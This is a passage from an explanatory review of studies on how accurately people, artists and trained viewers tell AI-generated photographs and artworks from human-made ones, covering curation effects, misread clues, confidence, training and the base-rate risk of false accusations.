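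Kamali and colleagues also conclude that people detect AI images more easily as scenes become more complex. Their averages only partly support this. Accuracy on AI images was 72.7% for close-up portraits, 77.2% for full-length figures, 76.2% for posed groups and 73.4% for candid groups, which they had ranked as the most complex. Better evidence is that 16% of portraits were among the hardest tenth of images, compared with 3% of posed groups. A portrait with a blurred background gives the generator fewer chances to make a mistake. But the team had also built Stable Diffusion pipelines that were particularly good at portraits, and this extra work may explain some of the difference.

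### What curation does to the clues

Kamali and colleagues picked their 450 images from more than 3,000, choosing ones that didn't look AI-generated at first glance. To test how much this selection mattered, they took 39 of the chosen images, ran each one's prompt again at least 11 times, and showed people all 482 results. The chosen images were harder to identify than 84% of the new ones. For one Stable Diffusion prompt, 37% of people identified the chosen image as AI. Of the twelve new versions, 42% identified the most convincing one, 59% a typical one and 83% the least convincing.

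Comparing images from the same prompt isolates the effect of selection better than comparing different experiments. The effect averaged about 8 percentage points for Midjourney, 17 for Stable Diffusion and 19 for Firefly. It was much larger for the hardest images, at 31 points where 30% to 50% of people had identified the chosen image, compared with 4 points where more than 80% had.

Someone choosing images carefully would probably gain less than the 31 points. The researchers picked the images for this comparison knowing that they had fooled people, so most new versions were bound to do worse. Someone selecting by eye doesn't know in advance which image will fool strangers, and will sometimes keep a bad one. Even so, the chosen image beat all of its new versions for 18 of the 39 prompts.

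The prompt also mattered. Some prompts, such as one for a faculty portrait of an American woman, repeatedly produced convincing images. Others, such as one for a family photo of a woman astronaut with her husband and two toddlers, nearly always produced images that people could identify as AI-generated. A person can therefore avoid errors by choosing an easy subject as well as by discarding bad outputs.

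Curation probably has a similar effect on art, since it also removes pictures with visible faults. The size of the effect is unknown because the studies of paintings described here did not make the same comparison. The photographs also came from 2024 generators. If newer generators make fewer errors, curation may matter less.

### Clues that people read backwards

Like the people in Noll's experiment, viewers sometimes notice a real difference and draw the wrong conclusion from it. In the clearest example, from *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023), 124 white American adults looked at real and AI-generated photographs of white faces. They called 66% of the AI faces human, but only 51% of the real ones.

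To find out why, the team asked another 610 people to rate the same faces on 14 qualities, such as how familiar, attractive or well proportioned they looked, without mentioning that some were AI-generated. The team then checked how each quality differed between AI and real faces, and how it related to the earlier judgments. The AI faces looked better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable, all of which participants in the first experiment had tended to take as signs of a real person. Those participants were right to be suspicious of very attractive or symmetrical faces, but the qualities they misread influenced their judgments nearly twice as much as those they read correctly. They also ignored some useful differences, including how average a face looked.

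A simple machine-learning model given only these human ratings classified 94% of the faces correctly. So people had the information available but failed mainly because they used it badly. But the analysis is correlational. The team did not alter a face's proportions and check whether judgments changed, so the exact contribution of each quality is uncertain.

Miller and colleagues argue that the generator produced unusually average faces because it was trained on so many similar ones, about 69% of them white. When they reanalysed an earlier experiment, they found the reversal for white faces but not for others, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

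The effect doesn't seem to carry over to newer systems. Miller's faces came from StyleGAN2, an adversarial network. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) used faces of several ethnicities from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. Its 172 participants classified 65% of faces correctly and called real faces human more often than they did AI faces. They also rated the AI faces as slightly more distinctive than the real ones, the opposite of what Miller found.

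The usefulness of smooth skin as a clue also changed. Miller's participants relied on it heavily, although it barely differed between AI and real faces. In the newer experiment, it was the only one of eight listed clues whose reported use was associated with higher accuracy. The two studies used different people and different mixes of faces, so the generator may not fully explain the difference. Still, a clue that is useless for one generator can be useful for another, and someone who learned the signs a few years ago may now be relying on the wrong ones.

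Something like Miller's reversal may happen with paintings. An AI-made street scene could look more like people's idea of an Impressionist painting than a real one does. Alexander's participants judged the AI-made Impressionist pictures to be human-made more often than the one real example, by Gauguin. But none of these studies measured how typical the paintings looked, so this explanation is a conjecture.

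### Are confident viewers right?

Miller and colleagues also found that people who made more errors on AI faces were more confident, with a correlation of 0.39. They interpret this to mean that the people who were worst at the task were the least aware of it. But confident people may just have answered "human" more often, which would also explain why people who made fewer errors on real faces were more confident.

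Their stronger evidence is that 59% of participants were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. This makes sense if people took clues to mean the opposite of what they do, because the faces with the strongest clues would then lead to the most confident mistakes.

Confidence is more informative with newer generators. Ivory's participants rated their confidence at 3.83 out of 5 when they were right and 3.51 when they were wrong. A randomly chosen right answer would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong answer from the same person about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 1,667 adults judged portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 and averaged 85%. Those who rated their own ability higher tended to score higher, with a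 correlation of 0.38. Confidence may be about as reliable as the clues behind it, though no experiment here tested that directly.

There is less evidence for art. Alexander asked participants which picture they were most confident a human had made, and Chen and colleagues found that 30% of the pictures participants named were AI-made. Across the whole test, about 42% of the pictures that participants called human were AI-made, so they were more accurate about the picture they were most confident in. Some of that advantage must come from people naming paintings they already knew. The third most popular choice, named by 524 people, was the AI-made *Paris Scene*.

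## Do artists and people trained in art do better?

Working artists do better than other people, at least on pictures from the generators of early 2024. In the largest test of artists, professionals judged about three in four pictures correctly, compared with about three in five for members of the public. The evidence is much weaker for people who have studied art but may not make it for a living. In one experiment from 2025, viewers with professional art training did no better than guessing.

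### The largest test of artists

Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024), in *Organic or Diffused*, gave the same task to three groups. The first was 177 paid participants from the online survey service Prolific, none of them full-time artists. The second was 3,803 professional artists who volunteered after the team appealed on social media. The third was 13 prominent artists whom the researchers already knew to have experience spotting AI images.

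Fifty-three artists lent 280 works in seven styles: anime, cartoon, fantasy, oil or acrylic, photography, sketch and watercolour. To get AI-made pictures with similar subjects, Ha and colleagues ran a captioning program on ten works in each style and gave the captions to five generators, which produced 350 pictures. With the artists' consent, they also cropped signatures out of the human-made works, because a signature would have shown that a person made the work. They do not report selecting only the best outputs, so the AI-made pictures were probably closer to what a generator typically makes than to what a skilled user would post.

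Each participant saw 20 random pictures, one at a time, and rated each on a five-point scale from confidently human to confidently AI, with "not sure" in the middle. The team excluded "not sure" answers and answers about any picture the participant had seen before. Skipping doubtful pictures tends to raise a score, so all three groups' scores are probably slightly inflated compared with those from the AI Art Turing Test, which offered only "human" and "AI".

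| Group | People | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General users | 177 | 59% | 41% | 41% | 0.47 |
| Professional artists | 3,803 | 75% | 24% | 25% | 1.38 |
| Experts | 13 | 83% | 21% | 15% | 1.87 |

The error rates are more informative here than the accuracy column. Five eighths of the pictures in the main set were AI-made, so someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored 62.5%, more than the general users did.

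General users in Ha and colleagues' study had some ability to tell human art from AI images. Their d′ of 0.47 was clearly above zero and close to the 0.53 of Alexander's readers, so Ha and colleagues' conclusion that they cannot tell the two apart is too strong. The professionals' sensitivity was about three times as high. The conversion formula suggests that general users would have been right about 63% of the time, professionals 84% and experts 91% if each group had judged pairs instead of single pictures.

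The experts' figures rest on very few answers. Thirteen people judged up to 20 pictures each, and after the exclusions the published percentages correspond to 18 mistakes in 123 answers about AI-made pictures and 16 mistakes in 77 answers about human-made ones. With only 77 answers, the false-positive rate of 21% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The experts were probably better than other professionals at catching AI-made pictures, but there is no good evidence that they mistook human-made pictures for AI-made ones less often.

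The same experts later judged another 20 pictures each, which the team had treated with Glaze, a program that makes faint changes to an image to stop generators from copying an artist's style. The experts missed 9% of the AI-made pictures and wrongly flagged 24% of the human-made ones as AI-made. Across the two rounds, they seem to have wrongly flagged 36 of 162 human-made pictures, or 22%, so their high error rate on human-made pictures in the main test was probably not due to chance.

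General users and professionals also judged 40 hybrids, AI-generated images that a person had partly painted over. Both groups answered much as they did for ordinary AI images. An illustrator who paints over a generated background can therefore expect viewers to call the result AI fairly often, but any figure based on 40 pictures that the team gathered from social media is uncertain.

### Easier and harder pictures

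Professional artists did best on cartoons (82%, against 64% for general users), fantasy art (82%) and anime (79%). They scored 76% on photography, 71% on watercolours, 70% on sketches and only 66% on oil and acrylic paintings, where general users scored 57%.

One possible reason is that a fantasy illustration usually contains more details to check, such as buckles, hands and repeated ornaments. Another is that artists recruited through social media may mostly be digital illustrators, who know cartoons and fantasy art from making them. Ha and colleagues don't report scores by artists' medium, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

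The generator mattered at least as much as the style. The next table gives the share of each generator's pictures that people correctly called AI.

| Generator | General users | Professional artists | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 68% | 84% | 96% |
| Fine-tuned versions of it from the website Civitai | 67% | 84% | 90% |
| DALL-E 3 | 61% | 68% | 87% |
| Adobe Firefly | 51% | 75% | 65% |
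| Midjourney v6 | 50% | 62% | 87% |

The same human-made pictures serve as the comparison for all five generators, so each group has one false-positive rate, and its sensitivity (d′) can be calculated for each generator. For professionals, d′ was about 1.7 on Stable Diffusion XL but only about 1.0 on Midjourney v6, compared with about 0.2 for general users on Midjourney.

The experts did poorly on Firefly, the newest of the five generators. Ha and colleagues suggested that they had learned the flaws of popular generators but weren't yet used to Firefly's. This is plausible, but it rests on only 23 Firefly pictures, of which the experts missed eight. The professionals, who gave thousands of answers in total, identified Firefly pictures more often than Midjourney ones, so newness alone can't explain which generators were hard to identify.

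Nobody seems to have repeated this test with artists on images from 2025 or 2026 generators, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. The public has probably become worse at telling AI art from human art since early 2024. The figures from Emberson and Das imply that d′ fell by up to about 0.45 between early Midjourney models and recent ones. If artists' d′ had fallen that much since early 2024, professionals would now score about 68% in a balanced test, and experts about 76%. The fall since Midjourney v6 should be smaller, because v6 was not an early model. But artists seem to rely more than other people on errors of detail, so they could lose more of their advantage as generators make fewer of these errors.

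### What the experts noticed

Professional artists most often named consistency as their reason for judging anime, cartoon and fantasy pictures. For anime, they commented on hands, hair, eyes and lines. In fantasy art, they looked for armour or symbols that should have been symmetrical but weren't. The 13 experts found AI-made pictures too clean and evenly detailed, with little variety in composition or edges, and with ornaments that merged into one another.

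Ha and colleagues then showed the experts the six AI-made pictures that had fooled the most professionals and asked how they would identify each as AI.

Some answers concerned the materials. An artist usually makes a sketch in either pencil or charcoal, but in one picture the lines looked like a blend of the two, with an odd halo around them and a "crunchiness" that belonged to neither. According to the researchers, a generator learns from many pictures called sketches and mixes their features without linking each kind of mark to the tool that makes it. In an otherwise rough oil painting, the experts picked out a perfectly round moon with clean edges, which looked like digital work.

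They had a firmer test for watercolour, because the paint is transparent and spreads in wet paper. A painter can't normally put white over a dark wash, so watercolourists work from light to dark and leave the paper bare where they want white. One of the six pictures had white strokes over the dark parts of an animal's quills. Another had a highlight that could only have been added after the dark paint beneath it, and water stains that spread in the wrong pattern.

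The remaining clues were details a person would have had no reason to draw. The light in a figure's two eyes did not match. The tips of the hair flowed against the rest, and loose strands floated behind a neck. In one portrait the fringe just touched an eyebrow, an awkward meeting of lines that illustrators learn to avoid.

These observations are much more specific than "it looks fake" and draw on knowledge that most viewers don't have. But they are weak evidence that the experts would have recognized the pictures as AI-made unaided, because the experts already knew the answer when they started looking. A fair check would also have asked them to find faults in human-made pictures they had been told were AI-made, and they would probably have found many.

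The rules have exceptions too. Watercolourists sometimes add highlights in opaque white paint, and some artists combine pencil with charcoal. Someone using a simulated watercolour brush on a tablet can put any colour over any other, so white over dark shows only that the picture isn't a traditional watercolour on paper.

Experts sometimes mistook human errors for signs of AI. In a painting of a moonlit bedroom, the latch in the window's shadow was in a slightly different place from the latch on the window itself. Experts took this for a machine's inconsistency, but a person had painted it and not been careful enough. When the researchers told the experts their results, many were frustrated at having accused human artists. They explained that they had noticed real errors, which probably came from inexperience.

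Experts seem to compare a picture with what a competent artist would have done, and a beginner's picture can fail that comparison as easily as an AI-generated one. Experts are therefore probably most likely to falsely accuse less skilled artists of using AI, while ordinary viewers mostly accuse artists who work in a polished digital style.

The best-known critique of this kind comes from Ilzo, a digital artist and friend of Alexander's who tried an early version of the AI Art Turing Test. According to Astral Codex Ten, she identified several AI-made pictures that he had thought were well disguised. He particularly liked *Ancient Gate*, an AI-made picture of a ruin by Piotr Binkowski, and asked her what was wrong with it.

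Ilzo replied that the details of a real picture have a logic, whereas the gate was "superficially detailed, but all the details are bad and incoherent". Its patches of red and blue paint suggested wear, but she could not tell what the building would have looked like when new. Round ornaments on the left, centre and right seemed meant to match but differed in size and colour. The left column had a doorway with a massive lintel. One would expect another in the right column, but it had two and a half arches that trailed off. She added that human artists who don't know what a detail should be leave it vague so that nobody looks closely, whereas the meaningless parts of the gate were as sharp as everything else.

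This description gives viewers something useful to look for, and it fits the experts' remarks about intention. But it isn't evidence that artists see what others miss, because *Ancient Gate* was easy to identify, and only about 9% of participants took it for human work. Most of the others presumably couldn't have explained what was wrong with the arches, but they reached the same verdict as Ilzo.

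### Smaller gains in other tests

In the AI Art Turing Test itself, artists did better than other participants but by a modest margin. Astral Codex Ten gives an average of 66% for professional artists, against 60% for everyone. Chen and colleagues divided the same participants by how familiar they said they were with human art:

| Familiarity with human art | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basically none | 1,512 | 59.0% |
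| Occasional reading or museum visits | 5,142 | 60.1% |
| Regular interest, perhaps as an amateur artist | 2,074 | 63.1% |
| Job or greatest passion, self-described expert | 379 | 66.9% |

The gain is steady, and the groups are large enough that it isn't luck. Sensitivity (d′) rises from about 0.46 to about 0.87, which is less than half the difference between general users and professionals in the study by Ha and colleagues.

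Some of the experts' advantage must come from recognising paintings, since the human-made set included works by Gauguin, Klee, Miró and Hockney. But a rough calculation suggests that recognition can't explain all of it. The self-described experts got about four more pictures right than people with no familiarity. Participants already called 63% of the human-made pictures human, so recognising one adds only about 0.37 of a correct answer on average. To account for the whole gap, experts would have needed to recognise roughly eleven more of the 24 human-made works than the least familiar group. A few experts may have, but many of the works were recent digital illustrations, and eleven seems too many for the average expert.

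A study from China had a much less encouraging result. In *Judging AI-generated paintings*, Huang, Shen and Gan (2026) showed 356 people six pairs of pictures in March 2025. Each pair contained a museum painting, such as Frans Hals's *The Merry Drinker*, and a version of it made with Stable Diffusion 3.5. Viewers correctly identified the AI-made picture 54.9% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.17.

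The 78 people with no art background scored 46.6%, the 221 with some background 58.4%, and the 57 with a professional background 52.6%. Only the group with some background did reliably better than guessing. It also did reliably better than the group with no background, but the professional group did not differ reliably from either.

Accuracy varied widely between pairs. For the Hals, 86% of viewers chose correctly, perhaps because the generated version had smoothed out the loose brushwork in the face and hand. For Grant Wood's *American Gothic*, only 33% did, so two thirds mistook the real painting for the AI-made one. Only 40% were right about a sixteenth-century portrait by Giovanni Battista Moroni.

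Huang and colleagues point out that *American Gothic* has smooth surfaces, firm outlines and a stiff, geometric arrangement, features that many people associate with machines. The mistake resembles the one Noll's participants made with Mondrian in 1966. However, Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the picture, or ask whether viewers knew the originals.

People with more art training did not report looking at different things, either. Of the 245 viewers who ranked four kinds of detail by importance, 47% put faces first and 31% put hands first, while 60% put the background last. Professionals ranked hands first somewhat more often than untrained viewers did (41% against 26%), but with only 39 professionals and 46 untrained viewers, the difference could easily be chance. If viewers really did neglect the background, they neglected a part of the picture where generators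 often leave mistakes, at least in photographs.

van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, also found no clear link between art experience and accuracy. They showed 137 students at an Australian university fifty pairs, each with a lesser-known work by a famous painter and a DALL-E 2 picture in a similar style. The students rated their own interest in art, their knowledge of art history and how artistic they were, and the team combined the three ratings into one measure of expertise. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.16, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

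With 137 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about zero and 0.32, so this result does not establish a link and is far from ruling one out. The students rated their knowledge of art history at 28 out of 100 on average, so the sample contained few experts.

*Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images* (Velásquez-Salamanca, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez, 2025) surveyed 71 visual professionals and 90 other people using stock-type images. The professionals had studied or worked in fields such as photography, film, design and advertising. The professionals identified 62% of the AI-made images, hardly more than the other group's 60%. On human-made images, which came from a stock library, they were right 83% of the time, against 75% for the other group. These figures imply a d′ of about 1.25 for the professionals and 0.93 for the rest. The professionals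 did better mainly because they less often mistook human-made images for AI-made ones, perhaps because many of them handle stock photographs at work. The set included only eight human-made images, so this result may not hold for other images.

Training also affected how people rated AI-made art in an experiment that did not test detection. In *Dual-pathway processing of AI-generated Chinese ink painting*, Qin, Chai and Zhong (2026) asked 60 trained ink painters and 60 people without art training to rate traditional, AI-made and human-made digital ink paintings. Nobody told the participants who had made the works. Both groups gave the traditional paintings about 77 out of 100 for cultural authenticity, meaning how genuinely connected a work felt to the tradition. For authenticity, the painters gave the AI-made works an average of 39, while the untrained participants gave them 50. Both groups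 rated the AI-made works at about 65 for expressiveness.

The painters may have noticed faults in the brushwork that others missed, or they may have judged the same visible differences more strictly. Qin and colleagues also chose AI-made works that ranged from high to low on a computed score for ink-painting qualities, so the set deliberately included some poor imitations. A low authenticity rating does not necessarily mean that the viewer thought AI made the work, since a human painter who breaks with tradition could get one too.

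### Why the results disagree

The most obvious difference between the studies is what they count as art expertise. The professionals who volunteered for Ha and colleagues make pictures, and most of the clues the experts described concern how a picture is made, such as which layer of paint goes on first or where an illustrator would stop adding detail. Someone can know a lot about Hals without ever having had to make these decisions. Huang and colleagues defined a "professional art background" as formal training in an art-related discipline, and half of the 20 people with this background in an extra eye-tracking session were doctoral students. Razak's high-school art students did no better than Alexander's blog readers.

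This explanation is attractive but untested. Nobody has shown the same pictures to both working illustrators and art historians, and the self-described experts in the AI Art Turing Test could have been either.

Effort probably matters as well. Professional artists spent longer on the pictures than general users did, and in the Northwestern experiment with photographs, looking longer raised accuracy on AI images by up to ten percentage points. The Australian students took part for course credit, so they had little reason to take their time. They got through 100 pairs (fifty of them fillers) in about five minutes, or three seconds a pair, and the pictures were only 200 pixels wide, too small for anyone to inspect the brushwork.

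Many artists also have strong feelings about AI, which may make them look more closely. In the AI Art Turing Test, people who said they hated AI art averaged 64%, nearly as high as professional artists overall, and professional artists who hated it averaged 68%. Chen and colleagues measured a sensitivity (d′) of 0.72 for the participants most negative about AI art and 0.53 for the most positive. The cause may instead run the other way, because people who notice the flaws have more reason to dislike the pictures. Astral Codex Ten favours this second explanation, at least for some people.

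The advantage of professional artists is harder to measure because they volunteered, while the general users were paid. More than 4,000 people answered the appeal by Ha and colleagues, and those who believed they could spot AI images were presumably keener to take part. Some of the 16-point gap in accuracy may therefore come from how the two groups were recruited rather than from artists' skill. In the AI Art Turing Test, where everyone volunteered, the gap between self-described experts and people unfamiliar with art was eight points.

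The choice of pictures accounts for much of the rest. Alexander's screening removed many of the inconsistencies that artists rely on. Huang and colleagues went further by generating 120 candidates, partly by having the software repaint the original, and keeping six that stayed close to it and had no conspicuous faults. A close copy of *American Gothic* has Wood's composition, pitchfork and window, so an artist who looks for signs of intention will find them in both pictures and be left with only the surface to judge.

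The test also used only six pairs, and accuracy varied between them with a standard deviation of about 19 points. The choice of pictures alone therefore gives the overall score of 54.9% a standard error of nearly 8 points. Without the Hals, the average would have been 49%. The sample of 57 professionals is small too, and its results are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a lead of almost 14 points over people with no art background. Even that lead is smaller than the 21 points that the other study's gap would imply for pairs. This suggests that the difference between the two studies is not just chance and that the close copies reduced the advantage of training.

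Professional artists are probably better than other people at telling ordinary AI-generated images from human art. Their advantage likely falls between the modest gap in Alexander's test and the large one Ha and colleagues found. It is unclear whether much of it remains when the AI images are carefully selected or come from a 2026 generator. Art education by itself seems to add little.

### How far to trust an expert's accusation

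Suppose that a competition receives 1,000 pictures and bans AI-made ones, that 100 of them are AI-made all the same, and that the organisers ask an expert to check every entry. An expert with the error rates in the first table would flag 85 of the 100 AI-made pictures, which sounds impressive. The same expert would also flag 21% of the 900 human-made ones, which is 187 pictures. That makes 272 flagged entries, or about 27% of the total. The share of them that people had made is:

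$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.208}{0.9 \times 0.208 + 0.1 \times 0.854} \approx 0.69$$

More than two thirds of the accusations made by judges who are right 83% of the time would be false. The share of false accusations would be 74% for an ordinary professional artist, and it was about 85% for the viewers in the AI Art Turing Test.

How often accusations are right depends heavily on how common AI-made pictures are. If half the entries were AI-made, only about 20% of the flagged pictures would be human-made. If about a fifth of the entries were AI-made, half of the flagged pictures would be human-made. An expert can therefore build a good record in a forum full of AI images and then do much worse when judging a competition where nearly everyone follows a ban on them.

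An expert could protect artists from false accusations by flagging only the pictures that look most clearly AI-made. With a d′ of 1.87, and assuming normal distributions of equal variance, an expert who set the cut-off so that only 1% of human-made pictures were flagged would still catch about 32% of the AI-made ones. In the same competition, that means 32 correct accusations, 9 false ones, and 68 AI-made pictures missed. At this level of sensitivity, no cut-off keeps both false accusations and missed pictures low.

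Asking for a second opinion would still leave many false accusations. If two experts made their mistakes independently and the organisers acted only when both said "AI", the flagged pictures would include 73 AI-made and 39 human-made ones, so about a third of the accusations would be false. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both experts would see the same misleading details, such as a misplaced window latch. Two thirds of viewers, for example, made the same wrong choice about *American Gothic*.

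These calculations assume that judges have only the picture. In practice, organisers can ask for sketches or layered files before accusing anyone, so Ha and colleagues recommend that artists keep work in progress or time-lapse recordings.

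## Can exposure, practice or software improve detection?

Practice can make people better at telling AI images from real photographs, at least when the test uses the same generators as the practice. Researchers know little about whether practice helps with art, because nearly all the controlled experiments used photographs. Software has been more accurate than people in several tests, but the main results for art date from 2024.

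### Familiarity with AI images

A painter may never have used an image generator, and someone who makes hundreds of Midjourney pictures a week may never have held a brush. The AI Art Turing Test therefore asked about familiarity with AI art separately from familiarity with human art. Chen and colleagues report these averages:

| Familiarity with AI art | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basically none | 1,429 | 58.1% |
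| Occasionally looks at or generates it | 6,629 | 60.9% |
| Regularly generates or critiques it | 1,003 | 64.9% |
| Job or greatest passion, self-described expert | 63 | 63.9% |

Regular users got between three and four more pictures right, out of fifty, than people with no familiarity. This gap is almost as large as the one between self-described experts in human art and people who knew nothing about it, which was about four pictures. The 63 AI-art experts did no better than regular users, but the average for such a small group is uncertain by about one picture either way.

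Looking at AI images might teach people to recognise them. *Human vs. AI* (2024) reports a similar pattern for photographs and interprets this as a sign that people can train the ability.

But the same pattern could appear even if exposure didn't improve detection. People who readily notice flaws in AI images may be drawn to critiquing them. Regular users may be younger or know more about human art. Some may have seen particular pictures before, since AI hobbyists supplied them. Participants also rated their familiarity after the test, so those who felt they had done well may have rated it higher. To find out whether exposure helps, researchers would need to assign it at random or follow the same people over time.

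Everyday exposure may not teach much, because people scrolling through a feed rarely find out which pictures were AI-made and can go on using a bad rule for years. In an experiment on writing, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who learned after each answer whether they were right averaged 65.1%, compared with 55.4% for people who got no feedback. Several people in the no-feedback group, but none in the feedback group, were consistently wrong, probably because they stuck to a flawed strategy.

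### Why some portraits are easy

Ordinary viewers sometimes do very well without lessons. For *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) showed 70 real portraits to ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, had each system write a prompt to recreate each one, and used the prompts to generate matching portraits. From August 2025 to January 2026, 1,664 volunteers each saw four practice portraits with answers and then judged twenty more, half of them real. On average, they judged 85.2% correctly.

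Accuracy fell with age. Kim and colleagues reanalysed the data and found averages of 88.5% for people in their twenties, 80.5% for those in their forties and 65.9% for those in their sixties. Unfamiliarity with AI may explain some of this decline, but it was also steeper on phones, at about 0.6 points per year of age, than on computers, at 0.2. Small screens may be harder for older people, or the older people who used computers may have differed in other ways from those who used phones.

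People who said they encountered AI images more often were somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of 0.25 among phone users and 0.13 among computer users. Among phone users, most of this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for age, confidence and other factors. Confidence was more strongly linked to accuracy, but participants rated their confidence after the test, so it may partly reflect how easy they had found the portraits. Kim and Kim point out that their study covers a single period and cannot show that people have improved.

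The pictures probably explain most of the difference between this 85% and the 60% in the AI Art Turing Test. All the AI portraits came from two generators, which the researchers used in the same way throughout, and every participant had seen a labelled example from each. About two thirds of participants said they had looked for a painting-like appearance, and about as many said they had looked at texture. Someone who learned to recognise the look of these two generators could use that knowledge on every AI portrait in the test.

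A painting-like appearance can reveal that a photograph is fake, but it doesn't help viewers identify a fake painting. Alexander's AI pictures also imitated many styles, and he left out the house style he expected everyone to know. Careful selection can make even fake photographs of people hard to judge, as it did with Pavão's Midjourney images.

Newer generators do not always make pictures that are harder to detect. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, used StyleGAN3, a specialised face generator of the older adversarial kind, and took their real photographs from the same public collection as Kim and Kim. Untrained members of the public recognised only 31% of the AI faces. Their average d′ was −0.49, worse than guessing, while people in their twenties in the portrait study averaged about 2.3. The two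 studies tested different people, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Do lessons work?

No peer-reviewed experiment seems to have tested whether training helps people detect AI art. Students at the University of Groningen have tried inductive learning, in which people study examples of AI and human art and work out the difference for themselves. *Can We Unlearn to Get Tricked* (Landzettel, 2024) applied this method to paintings, with the examples spaced out in time. *AI or Art*, another student thesis, describes a similar experiment and suggests that people may already be learning from the AI images they see in daily life. This is plausible, but student theses are weak evidence, and a larger experiment is needed to test the idea.

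The evidence for photographs is better. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of five short lessons: a written list of common errors, the same list with example images, an error-finding game, practice with feedback, or an explanation of how generators work. The lessons raised accuracy on AI images by up to 13 percentage points without making people more suspicious of real ones.

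Training often makes people more suspicious. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, describe an earlier experiment in which trained participants did nearly 20 points better on AI faces but 5 points worse on real ones. People who learn only what is wrong with AI images may start to see the same faults in real ones.

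Their own experiment had a different result. They tested 32 US intelligence analysts on 40 images, gave them a 30-minute lesson on the five types of fault described earlier, and tested them on 40 more. Accuracy rose from 72% to 81%. Most of the gain came from real photographs, on which the analysts improved by 14 points, perhaps because they had learned which oddities to ignore.

With only 32 people, the overall gain could plausibly be anywhere between 3 and 15 points. The researchers swapped the two sets of images for half the analysts, so the gain did not come from an easier second set. But no group took both tests without the lesson, so some of the gain could have come from practice on the first 40 images.

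Gray and colleagues show why a large gain on AI images can be misleading. Their five-minute training pointed out faults in six AI faces and then gave feedback on ten practice judgments. They tested it on separate groups of ordinary people and of super-recognizers, people with an exceptional ability to remember and match faces:

| Group | AI faces recognised, untrained | AI faces recognised, trained | d′, untrained | d′, trained |
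|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 31% | 51% | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Super-recognizers | 41% | 64% | 0.02 | 0.74 |

Training helped members of the public recognise 20 percentage points more of the AI faces, but their performance rose only from worse than chance to chance level. Part of the gain came from a greater readiness to answer "not real". After training, super-recognizers could tell AI faces from real ones. Gray and colleagues note that the training works only if the images contain visible errors.

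Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, avoided that requirement. They used Miller and colleagues' finding that people notice real differences between AI and human faces but often misread them. Their training drew attention to six overall qualities, including symmetry, memorability and expressiveness, without telling people how to use them. All 45 participants improved on faces they had not seen in training, and average accuracy nearly doubled. Comparison with a separate group that took the test twice without training showed that practice at the test could not explain the gain. The team also replicated the result online.

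In MacLaurin's report, *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, one of the researchers says that less than an hour of training improved detection of AI faces by nearly 30%. If that means percentage points and accuracy nearly doubled, it must have started at a little over 30%, much like that of the untrained public in Gray's experiment. The improvement was so large partly because people had been taking signs of an AI face as signs of a real one. Training may help much less when viewers start with no useful clues.

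Much less is known about how long the benefit lasts. The analysts and Gray's participants took their second test immediately after the lesson. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, Dawel's team is still working on making the gains last. Geissler and colleagues retested people on different images after two weeks, but even a gain that lasted that long might not carry over to images from newer generators.

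### Why a skill can expire

Dawel and colleagues hope that overall impressions will remain useful for detection longer than visible errors will. Developers can fix a malformed ear more easily than a generator's tendency to produce average faces. Scientific American attributes this tendency to the way the generator learns.

However, the team trained people only on StyleGAN faces, and Dawel says they do not yet know whether the training works on other generators. In Ivory's experiment, Firefly faces looked slightly more distinctive than real ones, so a person who relied only on what they had learned from StyleGAN, that a distinctive face is probably real, would do slightly worse than guessing.

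Learning to detect AI images partly means learning the recurring features of particular generators, which may be why the expert artists had trouble with images from Firefly. The skill becomes less useful when people switch to another generator or its developer changes those features. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of studies that recorded where people looked, found no gaze pattern that reliably distinguished AI images. The clearest trend across its studies was that detection became harder as visible errors disappeared.

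A few years of progress in generators could plausibly cancel most of the benefit of a half-hour lesson. If the analysts leaned towards neither answer, their improvement from 72% to 81% corresponds to a rise in d′ of about 0.6. Epoch AI's figures imply that the public's d′ has fallen by up to about 0.45 as generators improved. The comparison is rough because the numbers come from different people and pictures.

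An experiment with software suggests that detection skills learned from photographs may not transfer to art. Ha and colleagues trained the published detection program DE-FAKE on images that Stable Diffusion XL had made from a standard set of photo captions. It scored 92% on more images of that kind but only 50% on the same generator's art. People may generalise better than this program did, but it isn't safe to assume that practice on faces will help them with watercolours.

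### Groups of viewers

A group can do better than its members if they make different mistakes. Suppose that each viewer's impression of a picture contains some error, and that the errors of any two viewers have a correlation of ρ. Averaging the impressions of n viewers then gives:

$$d'_{\text{group}} = d'\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

A viewer with a d′ of 0.5 is right about 60% of the time in a balanced test. Ten such viewers pooling their judgments would be right about 79% of the time if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, a value chosen only as an example, the ten would reach 68%, and no group, however large, could exceed 71%. If most people misread the same clue, as they did with StyleGAN faces, pooling their judgments makes the result worse.

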